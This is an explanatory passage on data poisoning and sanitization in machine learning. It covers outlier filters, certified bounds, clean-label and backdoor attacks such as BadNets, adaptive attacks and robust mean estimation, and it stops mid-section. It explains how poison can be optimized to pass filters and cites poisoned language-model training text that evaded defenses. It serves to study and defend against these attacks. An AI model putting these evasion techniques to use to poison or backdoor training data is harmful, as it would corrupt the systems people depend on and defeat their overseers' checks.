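# Filtering adversarial and poisoned data: why detection is weak for images, and how detecting an attack differs from withstanding it

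## What does it mean to sanitize data against an attacker?

Data sanitization means removing or cleaning suspicious data before a machine-learning model trains on it or responds to it. Ordinary faults in a dataset, such as blurred photographs or careless labels, occur by chance, but an attacker chooses hostile data to make the model fail, and often also to get past whoever checks the data.

The term comes from network security. An anomaly sensor learns what normal traffic on a network looks like and raises an alert at anything else. If the recorded traffic it learns from already contains an attack, the sensor learns that attack as normal and misses it later. In *Data Sanitization* (2007), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues proposed cleaning the recording before training, and in *Casting out Demons* (2008) they tested the idea at length. They cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and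 trained a small model on each. The models then voted on every packet in the next 100 hours, and the researchers dropped any packet that too many models called abnormal. They reasoned that a given attack appears in only a few slices, so most of the models will not have learned it. On one host the test traffic held 99 attack packets among about 775,000. A sensor called Anagram caught none of them after training on the raw recording and all of them after training on the sanitized one, while its false alarms rose from 0.07% to 0.10% of packets.

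NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits this work as the first sanitization procedure for unlabeled data. It also names the premise behind most later procedures, that poisoned samples typically differ from samples the attacker does not control. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) adopted the term for classifiers and defined it formally. The attacker adds a poisoned set $D_p$ to the clean data $D_c$. The defender chooses a feasible set $F$, for example by ruling out outliers, and trains only on $(D_c \cup D_p) \cap F$. The defense works only as well as $F$ matches the clean data, and a good match is hard to get with images.

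### Images as lists of numbers

An image reaches a model as a list of numbers, one per pixel if it is grayscale and three per pixel (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset is 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. A colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and the usual crop of a photograph from the ImageNet dataset is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Each number is normally an integer from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it between 0 and 1.

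Researchers mostly measure a change to an image with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same two changes differently. If every number in an ImageNet crop changes by one level, nobody will see it, and the ℓ∞ norm is 1/255 (about 0.004) while the ℓ2 norm is √150,528 / 255 (about 1.5). If only one number changes, from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1. This second change is 255 times as large as the first by the ℓ∞ norm, but smaller by the ℓ2 norm.

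An attacker's perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm, as in $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. These budgets are used for convenience and only roughly track what people notice. Joysula Rao of IBM criticized ℓ2 for this at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019).

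Many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in a model's output, so the number of inputs matters a good deal. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) works through the simplest case, a model that multiplies each of its $n$ input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every number by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A bigger picture has a larger $n$, so the same ε can produce a larger shift. At ε = 0.007, the shift is about 5.5$m$ for an MNIST digit and about 1,054$m$ for an ImageNet crop, though the real gap is narrower because weights tend to be smaller when there are more inputs.

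### Attacks on a finished model and attacks on its training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, at inference time, so that a trained model gets it wrong. The famous one started as a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues took GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, and worked out for each number in the picture whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error. Then they moved every number by ε in the harmful direction:

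$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y$ the correct label. The attack used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's rescaling. It changed the classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon", as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. The attack is fairly crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was designed for speed, not to find the smallest change that would work.

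Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model trained on them misbehaves. The poisoned fraction is the share of the training set that the attacker controls.

In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker tries to make a model perform badly overall. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that distinguished two handwritten digits. They took an image of one digit, labeled it as the other, and adjusted its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the error. When the digits were 7 and 1, the bottom of the mislabeled 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. Adding a single image of this kind to 100 training images raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack is powerful but hard to hide because, as NIST points out, routine accuracy checks usually reveal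 damage on this scale.

Targeted clean-label poisoning avoids both the wrong label and the visible damage. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted one chosen test image, say a fish, to come out as a dog. They started from a real picture of a dog, $b$, and searched for a poison $p$ that still looked like $b$ but that the network represented much as it represented the fish, $t$:

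$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta \|x - b\|_2^2$$

The function $f$ gives the image's learned features, the numbers inside a trained network that represent an input, which here were the 2,048 values in the layer just before the output. The constant $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble the dog. Anyone who labels the poison will correctly call it a dog. Training then shifts the boundary between the classes so that the poison falls on the dog side, and the fish, which is close to the poison in feature space, ends up on that side too.

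One poisoned image was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%. But the setting favored the attacker. Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training images, so it could fit every training image, including the poisoned one. When they retrained all the layers of a different network, they needed about 50 poisoned images per target and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

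A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto stop signs in traffic photographs, labelled those signs as speed-limit signs, and trained a sign detector on the result. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on unaltered data, so a user who tested it on clean pictures would have found nothing wrong. But it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the detector called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This attacker has to tamper with the training data and later place the trigger in an input.

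### Four different jobs

Suppose a company has scraped a million images from the web and fears that some are poisoned. Dealing with the poison could mean four things.

The company may only want to know whether the collection contains any poison. A yes-or-no answer is enough to reject a supplier, but it doesn't help repair the collection. The company may want to know which images are poisoned, so that it can delete them. It may want to purify the images, for example by blurring or regenerating each one, to try to destroy any hostile change while keeping the content. Purification doesn't require anyone to decide whether a given image was hostile. Or the company may care only about mitigation, which means that the final model behaves acceptably despite the attack, whether or not anyone detects it.

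*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) groups defenses for image classifiers by their inputs and outputs. Poisoned-data detection takes a training set and returns a cleaned set and a suspicious one. Purification takes an image submitted to the model and returns another image. Secure training takes a poisoned training set and returns a clean model, without listing the poisoned samples. The catalogue also includes a yes-or-no verdict, but it applies to a trained model, which is classified as backdoored or clean.

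Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. Correctly detecting that a dataset is poisoned doesn't remove the poison. Identifying 99 of 100 poisoned images may still not stop an attack, since Shafahi and colleagues needed only one when they retrained just the last layer. A training method can also reduce the effect of poison that nobody has located. How hard detection is compared with mitigation is a separate question. For adversarial examples, NIST reports a formal result that detection is as difficult as building a defense.

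### What a detector's error rates mean

A detector is a rule that flags an input as hostile or refuses to answer it. Its true-positive rate is the share of hostile inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so changing the threshold to catch more hostile inputs usually flags more clean ones too. A detector that flags every input has a true-positive rate of 100%, but its false-positive rate is also 100%.

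What these rates amount to in practice depends on how rare the attack is. Take the company's million images again and suppose that one in 10,000 is poisoned, which makes 100. A detector with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 99 of those. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean images, or 9,999. Of the 10,098 flagged images, then, about 1% are actually poisoned:

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098$$

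Whether this is a problem depends on what the company does with the flagged images. Discarding 1% of a training set often does little harm, although the clean images discarded with the poison are unlikely to be a random sample. Cretu and colleagues warned in 2007 that their filter would discard rare but legitimate traffic. Reviewing the flagged images by hand is much less attractive, because a reviewer would look at about a hundred clean images for each poisoned one and, if the poison were clean-label, would see nothing wrong with the poisoned one either. At inference time, each false flag means that a legitimate user gets no answer.

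The same arithmetic applies to real traffic in the 2007 experiment. After sanitization, Anagram's false-positive rate was 0.10%, a tenth of the rate in the made-up case, and attacks were about as rare, at one packet in 7,800. Cretu and colleagues counted 99 true alerts and 776 false ones, so about 11% of the alerts were real attacks. The company's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of its flagged images to be poisoned.

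### Attackers who know the defense

All of these rates are averages over existing attacks, but a real attacker can create new ones. If a detector misses 1% of known poisons, an attacker who understands why can try to make every new poison resemble that 1%.

Adaptive attacks are therefore important. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defense and is restricted only by the threat model. The threat model is the stated list of what the attacker can do, such as the perturbation budget or the fraction of the data they can poison. If the defender changes the defense in response, the evaluation has to start again with an attack on the new version. For adversarial examples, the relevant score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model handles correctly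 under the worst change within the budget.

Cretu and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own filter in 2008. The vote works because an attack appears in only a few time slices, so they put the same attack packet into every slice. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the host. They proposed that separate sites share their models of abnormal traffic, so that an attacker would have to flood all the sites at once.

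Steinhardt and colleagues assume a knowledgeable attacker because security engineers have long considered it bad practice to rely on secrecy, and because a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details of a defense. They add that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so success against known attacks cannot show that a defense will survive a new one. One can still object that this standard is too harsh, since few real attackers have read the defender's code and NIST itself calls the full-knowledge assumption very strong. NIST also describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain. A filter that stops only crude attacks would have been worth having there, because the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing anything optimal.

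*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts a decade in which researchers proposed defenses against adversarial examples and adaptive attacks then broke them. It concludes that no current defense satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Testing one's own defense with an adaptive attack has not been a sufficient safeguard. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defenses whose designers had tried such attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each must be tuned to a particular defense.

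## Can removing outliers from the training set stop poisoning?

A filter that removes outliers can stop an attacker who doesn't account for it. If the attacker plans around the filter, the result depends heavily on the dataset. In the best-known experiments, poisoning did less damage on two image datasets than on two text datasets.

Outlier filters assume that harmful poison looks different from clean data, since poison that resembled clean data should barely change what a model learns. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The defender fits an anomaly score to the whole training set, poison included, then discards the highest-scoring examples of each class (5% in the paper's experiments) and trains on the rest.

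They tried five scores. The simplest is $\|x - \mu_y\|_2$, the distance from an example $x$ to the centroid $\mu_y$ of its class, which is the average of all examples with label $y$. This score treats every direction alike. The slab score, $|(\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top (x - \mu_y)|$, counts only distance along the line joining the centroids of the two classes, on the theory that this is the direction that matters for telling them apart. The loss score, $\ell(\theta; x, y)$, is the error that a model $\theta$ makes on the example after training on the unfiltered data. It is high when the label doesn't seem to fit the content.

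The other two scores depend on the shape of the dataset. The subspace score is based on the assumption that clean data lie close to the span of a few main directions. The defender finds those directions by singular-value decomposition, collects them in a matrix $V$ and measures the size of the part of $x$ outside their span, $\|(I - VV^\top)x\|_2$. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour (Koh and colleagues used $k = 5$), so an isolated point scores high.

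### A limit on the worst possible attack

Steinhardt and colleagues tried to calculate the most damage any attack could do to a filtered model. Their defender combined the centroid and slab scores and trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimizes the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y\,\theta^\top x)$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The loss is zero for an example well inside the correct side of the boundary and grows without limit as the example moves farther onto the wrong side.

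The attacker adds $\rho n$ poisoned examples to $n$ clean ones. (Much of this literature measures poison against the clean data, so "30% poison" is about 23% of the combined set.) The central quantity is a contest between the two sides:

$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq F} \; \min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p)$$

$L$ is the total loss over all examples. The defender chooses the model that minimizes $L$, and the attacker chooses poison from the feasible set $F$ to make that minimum as high as possible. Since no example has a negative loss, the loss on the clean examples can't exceed $L$.

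Two assumptions connect $M$ to performance on new data. The loss on clean training data must be close to the loss on new data, and the clean examples that the filter discards must not matter much to the model. If either assumption fails, the bound may not hold.

Computing $M$ directly is awkward, so Steinhardt and colleagues reversed the order of the two players. For a fixed model, the worst poison is simply many copies of the single worst feasible point, which gives

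$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c) + \rho \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

$U(\theta)$ is a valid upper bound on $M$ for every $\theta$, so the algorithm searches for a $\theta$ that makes it low. It starts with all model weights at zero. In each round, it finds the feasible point with the highest loss, computes $U$, and adjusts the model to fit the clean data and that point better. After $\rho n$ rounds, the lowest $U$ found is the bound, and the collected points can be used as an attack. Training a model on them shows how close a real attacker can come to the bound. If the loss is convex and the filter is fixed in advance, the gap between the attack's result and the bound shrinks as the dataset grows.

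Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true centroids, which a real defender wouldn't know. They tested it on MNIST-1-7, where the task is to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and Dogfish, where it is to tell dogs from fish. They represented each Dogfish photograph by 2,048 learned features instead of its pixels. With 30% poison, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4% on either dataset. The certified limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish.

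The same filter did much worse on IMDB, a collection of reviews that a classifier sorts into positive and negative. Adding just 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Each review is represented as a list of 89,527 word counts. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the weakness to the many irrelevant words, which widen the range of poisoned reviews the filter accepts without moving the two classes further apart.

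### Poisoning the filter's own estimates

A real defender has to estimate the centroids from data that may contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated them this way, 30% poison raised the error from about 1% on both datasets to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish.

The attack on MNIST-1-7 put almost all its poison in one place, which pulled the centroid of one class towards the poison and rotated the line between the two centroids. The slab filter measures distance along this line, so points far outside its original limits now passed. The centroid filter was too loose to catch them by itself. But this takes a lot of poison. With 5% or less, the centroids moved little, and Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets as resilient.

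The defender could instead fit the filter to data the attacker can't change. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analyzed this for models that update after each new example, assuming that the attacker knows the filter but can't alter it. Limiting the size of each input was a weak defense, because the attacker could bring the model within a distance $\delta$ of a chosen target with a number of poisoned examples that grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$. A centroid filter could be useless or impossible to beat, depending on its threshold. The slab filter looked the most promising of those they studied.

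Even then, filters worked well when the data had few dimensions and well-separated classes, and less well on harder problems. The defender also has to get the clean data from somewhere. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone, but they leave open whether a small amount would be enough.

### Poison designed to pass the filters

Koh and colleagues limited the attacker to 3% poisoned data, too little to move the centroids far. None of the older attacks they tested got past the filters, but their own attacks did, by clustering the poisoned points and including the filter's limits in the optimization problem.

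An attacker can lower three of the outlier scores by placing several poisoned points close together. Each point then has near neighbours, so it passes the nearest-neighbour filter. The main directions of the dataset are more likely to capture the cluster, which lowers its subspace score. Fitting a cluster also reduces the total training loss more than fitting one stray point, so the loss on the poisoned points tends to fall.

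Koh and colleagues proved that, in an idealized case, an attacker can cluster poisoned points without losing any influence over the model. Their result applies to a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, with a fixed filter that accepts a convex set of points for each class. If an attacker can produce a model with some number of poisoned points, they can produce the same model with no more points, placed at just two locations, one per class. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker could add a little random noise to make the copies differ.

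The centroid and slab filters are harder to fool this way because 3% poison hardly affects them. But their stability also helps the attacker, who can work out roughly where the limits will be and search only inside them:

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq F} L(\hat\theta; D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p)$$

This is expensive to solve because each change to the poison changes the trained model. Koh and colleagues developed three approximations.

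The influence attack moves the poisoned points step by step in the direction that most increases the test loss. To avoid retraining every time a point moves, it estimates how moving a poisoned point $x$ changes the model's parameters $\theta$ as $-H^{-1}\,\partial^2 \ell / \partial\theta\,\partial x$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that point and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. After each step, it moves any point outside the feasible set to the nearest point inside.

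The KKT attack starts from the other end. The attacker picks "decoy" parameters $\theta_d$, a model that does badly on the test set but still fits the clean training data fairly well. One way to get such a model is to train on the clean data plus copies of difficult test examples with their labels flipped. The attacker then looks for two poisoned points, $x_+$ and $x_-$, that would make the defender learn the decoy. At the minimum of the training loss, the pulls of the clean and poisoned data on the parameters must cancel:

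$$g + \rho_+ \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_d; x_+, +1) + \rho_- \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_d; x_-, -1) = 0$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient of the clean data, and $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the amounts of poison in each class. This condition is an instance of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, which give the attack its name. Knowing the decoy also helps the attacker evade the loss filter, because the attacker can require the poison to have a low loss under the model that the defender is about to learn.

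The min-max attack adds that requirement to the 2017 algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues. Against the loss filter, this raised the error on Enron, a set of spam and ordinary emails, from 10.0% to 23.7%. In the same comparison, the KKT attack reached 22.5% and the influence attack 18.3%. The KKT attack took 27 seconds to reach 17% error, while min-max took 28 minutes and influence took 286 minutes.

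The table gives the errors with 3% poison. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and scored each attack by its result against the filter that worked best against it. The image results come from the influence attack and the text results from the min-max attack.

| Dataset | Numbers per example | Error with clean training data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST-1-7 (images) | 784 | 0.7% | little changed |
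| Dogfish (image features) | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron (emails) | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB (reviews) | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

On the Enron email dataset, about 124 poisoned emails added more than 20 percentage points of error. Koh and colleagues attribute this large effect to the loss function. If a defender could minimize the number of errors directly, an attacker who controlled 3% of the data could add only about 3 points of error on the training set. In practice, training minimizes a substitute such as the hinge loss, which has no upper limit, so a few badly fitted examples can outweigh many ordinary ones.

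Results on Dogfish were worse here than in the earlier experiment, which used ten times as much poison and true centroids. This is probably partly because the earlier filter was stricter. Steinhardt and colleagues set its limits at the 70th percentile of the clean data, while Koh and colleagues discarded only 5% of each class.

### Why MNIST-1-7 held up

MNIST-1-7 resists this kind of poisoning even without filters, so the filters may not explain the result on that dataset. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran the best available attacks against support vector machines trained without filtering. With 3% poison, the error rose by 2.4 points on MNIST-1-7 and by 31.9 points on Enron.

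Suya and colleagues explain the difference by measuring the data along the direction that the clean model uses to separate the classes. The distance between the class averages was 6.25 times the spread within the classes on MNIST-1-7, and 1.18 times on Enron. As a fraction of the full range open to poisoned points, that distance was 0.23 on MNIST-1-7 and only 0.01 on Enron, so an attacker on Enron could place poison far beyond the clean classes. These are correlations across a handful of datasets, although the researchers' theory for simple distributions is consistent with them.

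A filter helps by limiting the range of poisoned points an attacker can use. When Suya and colleagues added the centroid and slab filters to Enron, the ratio of class separation to that range rose from 0.01 to 0.11, although the separation itself stayed the same. The attack still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filters.

These results don't show that images in general are safe from poisoning, because telling a 1 from a 7 is an unusually easy problem. For 4s and 9s, which look more alike, Suya and colleagues found that poisoning raised error by 6.6 points without a filter. Koh and colleagues attacked a classifier for all ten MNIST digits, and 3% poison raised its error from 7.5% to 13.7% with the loss filter and to 15.2% with the centroid filter.

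### Weaker attackers and other goals

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of help by revealing the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training method. They then changed the training method on Enron without telling the attacker. When the defender stopped training early or used a different loss function, the attacks still beat four of the five filters, but the loss filter now prevented much of the damage. Stronger regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit individual examples, often made things worse for the defender because the model could no longer fit both the poison and the clean data.

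Koh and colleagues considered datasets too large to inspect by hand, so their attacks only had to pass automatic filters. The poisoned examples could look strange to a person, and their labels could be wrong.

All the classifiers were linear, so the training loss has a single lowest value that both the attacker and the defender can find. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, so the certificates don't carry over to them, and an attack that works on one training run may fail on the next. The attacks were also meant to raise the average error, which requires a large change to the model, whereas getting one image misclassified requires a much smaller change. The resilience of MNIST-1-7 is therefore weak evidence of resistance to targeted attacks such as the clean-label poisoning of Shafahi and colleagues.

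Recent work removes some of the attacker's advantages. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker knows the data and the model but not which defense is in place. The attack maximizes

$$\alpha \cdot \text{damage} - (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{risk of detection}$$

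so a low $\alpha$ keeps the poison close to the clean data. They tested it against three established defenses, including TRIM, which repeatedly trains on the examples that the current model fits best. In one small synthetic example, TRIM threw out several genuine points and kept all the poison, and the result was worse than using no filter. With the stealthiest attacks on real data, most of the defenses increased the error. Those attacks also did the least damage to an undefended model, so there was less for a defense to gain. The pattern was similar for neural networks.

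Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defense, BayesClean, which fits a model that estimates its uncertainty and rejects points too far outside the range it predicts. Poison that conflicts with the clean data widens this range, so the filter is less likely to discard good examples. Unlike TRIM, BayesClean doesn't need an estimate of the amount of poison. It beat most alternatives when poison exceeded roughly 20–30%, but was only competitive at lower levels. These tests used the same general-purpose attack, not one tailored to BayesClean.

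### Using a few known poisons

Clean-label poison poses a different problem for these filters because it can look statistically ordinary. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes most training-time defenses as largely ineffective against it. The poisoned text in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) similarly survived eleven data-level defenses, including one in which another model paraphrased every training example.

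Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, get better results on images by giving the defender some examples of the poison. On CIFAR-10, the defender starts with 20 images known to be clean, two from each class, and two known to be poisoned. A network trained on a separate dataset measures how similar every other image is to each of these 22. Each of the 22 counts as a vote for "clean" or "poisoned", with more weight for closer matches, and the defender removes any image for which the poisoned votes make up at least half the total.

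In tests on three targeted clean-label attacks, the SAGE filter found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000. It removed 769 to 995 images in all, less than 2% of the dataset, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. In one setting, another filter, EPIC, also reduced the attack's success rate to 5%, but it discarded about 20,000 images, of which only about 60 were poisoned. On the larger Tiny ImageNet dataset, SAGE found only half the poisoned images, but that still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

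Those two known poisons are hard to get. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of this type of poison, so they assume a slower forensic examination would find the two examples. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the two examples also came from the same attack and the same class as the remaining poison. Koh and colleagues had already objected to filters that learn from known outliers, because an attacker need not make new poison resemble the old. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to make new poison less similar to the known examples, or more similar to the clean ones.

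## Why do hostile images not look like outliers?

An image is a list of thousands of numbers, and its distance from other images mostly reflects random variation across all of them. An attacker's change can be large enough to mislead a model and still be hidden by that variation, unless the defender knows which direction to measure. Comparing many images can reveal the direction, but may require far more images than anyone has.

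This is easy to calculate in a simple model where a clean image consists of $d$ independent numbers, each from a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Real images don't fit this model, partly because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. But much of the theory starts from it, and it gives the defender the advantage of knowing exactly what clean data look like.

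### Measuring one image at a time

The squared length of a clean image $x$ is the sum of the squares of its $d$ numbers, which averages $d$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. For an ImageNet crop, $d$ is 150,528 and the standard deviation of the squared length is about 549. The length is about 388, give or take 0.7, so nearly all clean images are the same distance from the centre. The distance between any two of them is also nearly constant, at about 549, give or take 1, so a nearest-neighbour score offers little basis for telling images apart.

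Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, explain this concentration of distance with a high-dimensional orange, which is almost all peel. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the outer 0.1% of a ball's radius contains about 95% of its volume. They also show that nearly all the volume lies close to the equator, wherever one places the north pole. Similarly, a clean image of length 388 in the Gaussian model typically extends only about 1 in any direction chosen beforehand.

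Now let the attacker add a shift $\delta$ of length 3:

$$\|x+\delta\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + 2\,x\cdot\delta + \|\delta\|^2$$

The last term is 9, and the middle term averages zero with a standard deviation of 6. Neither is noticeable next to the ordinary variation of 549. But clean images have a standard deviation of only 1 along $\delta$, so the shift there is three standard deviations.

If the defender's threshold flags 1% of clean images, a test along the direction of the shift catches about 75% of the shifted images. A test of distance from the centre catches about 1.04%, hardly better than flagging images at random. The shift would need a length of about 41 to raise an image's squared distance from the centre by three standard deviations. Even then, the attacker could hide it by shrinking the rest of the image slightly. For the shift of length 3, a reduction of 0.003% is enough.

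The defender can't find the right direction by studying one image. Every clean image is about 388 standard deviations from the centre, measured along the line from the centre to that image, so a defender who searches all directions will find one in which any image looks extreme.

### Looking at many images together

Poisoned training images often have to shift a model in the same direction, which can make them detectable as a group. Suppose an attacker controls 1% of a training set the size of CIFAR-10 and places all the poisoned images at one point, at the typical distance of $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55.4$ from the centre. No single poisoned image is unusually far out, but together they move the dataset's average by $0.01 \times 55.4 \approx 0.55$.

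They also increase the variance along the line that joins them to the centre. Let $\rho$ be the poisoned fraction of the whole dataset, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ stand for a mean and a covariance matrix, with subscripts $c$ for clean data and $p$ for poison. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use the identity

$$\Sigma = (1-\rho)\,\Sigma_c + \rho\,\Sigma_p + \rho(1-\rho)\,(\mu_c-\mu_p)(\mu_c-\mu_p)^\top$$

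In the example, the last term adds $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 3{,}072 \approx 30$ to a variance that would otherwise be about 1. The increase is hard to miss once the defender measures the variance along that line.

An attacker can't easily shift the mean without also raising the variance in the direction of the shift. If a fraction $\rho$ of the points moves the mean by $\Delta$, those points must lie about $\Delta/\rho$ from the mean in that direction on average, which adds roughly $\Delta^2/\rho$ to the variance. Poison scattered in random directions may be impossible to distinguish from clean data, but its effects on the mean largely cancel. As Diakonikolas and Kane point out, the defender needs to find only the outliers that together move the mean.

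### The spectral filter

In 2016, two groups turned this idea into the first polynomial-time algorithms whose error grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d}$. The best-known version comes from Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. Their aim was to estimate the mean of data when an attacker has replaced some of the points. The spectral filter works as follows:

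1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of all the points.
2. Find the direction in which the points vary most. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the top eigenvalue.
3. If that variance is close to what clean data would give, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project the points onto that direction, find a cut-off beyond which there are many more points than a Gaussian would produce, delete those points and start again.

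Stopping at step 3 is safe because poison that moved the mean far would have raised the variance. If the top eigenvalue is at most $1+\lambda$, the error in the mean is at most on the order of $\sqrt{\rho\lambda}$, plus a term that depends on how well-behaved the clean sample is. Step 4 deletes some clean points, but in the version Diakonikolas and Kane analyze, at least two-thirds of the deleted points are poison, so the remaining data get cleaner each time.

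With enough data, the filter's error is at most a constant times $\rho\sqrt{\log(1/\rho)}$, however large $d$ is. A distance filter can't delete points at distance $\sqrt{d}$ without also deleting clean data, so an attacker can force an error of about $\rho\sqrt{d}$. When 1% of the data is poisoned, $\rho\sqrt{\log(1/\rho)}$ is about 0.02, while $\rho\sqrt{d}$ is 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 3.9 for an ImageNet crop. The 0.02 leaves out the constant, so the comparison is rough, but only the distance filter gets worse as images get bigger.

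The median of a single list of numbers resists outliers well. But if the defender takes the median of each pixel separately, each median can be off by about $\rho$, and over $d$ pixels these errors again add up to $\rho\sqrt{d}$. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the geometric median, which minimizes the total distance to all the points, has the same weakness. The Tukey median, another generalization, avoids this weakness, but the best known algorithms for it take time exponential in $d$.

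The other method, from *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016), first removes or down-weights extreme points. It then splits the directions into the half with the most variance and the half with the least. In the low-variance half, the ordinary mean is accurate. The method repeats the procedure on the high-variance half until almost no dimensions remain, then takes a median in those. The method's error grows with $\sqrt{\log d}$, which increases by a factor of 1.2 from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet size, while $\sqrt{d}$ increases by a factor of 7.

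These gains also appeared in experiments. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) ran the filter on synthetic data with hundreds of dimensions. The filter's error stayed almost as low as sampling noise allowed, while the errors of earlier methods rose with the dimension. They also tried it on genetic data from Europeans, which form a rough map of Europe when plotted along their two main directions of variation. A few corrupted samples ruined the map, and the filter restored it. But they first had to tune the filter's cut-offs, because implementing the theory directly often removed no outliers.

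The guarantee applies to the mean, and a good estimate of the mean doesn't make a classifier safe. An attacker who wants one particular photograph misclassified, as in the clean-label attack of Shafahi and colleagues, may need so few poisoned images that they barely move the mean.

### How many images the filter needs

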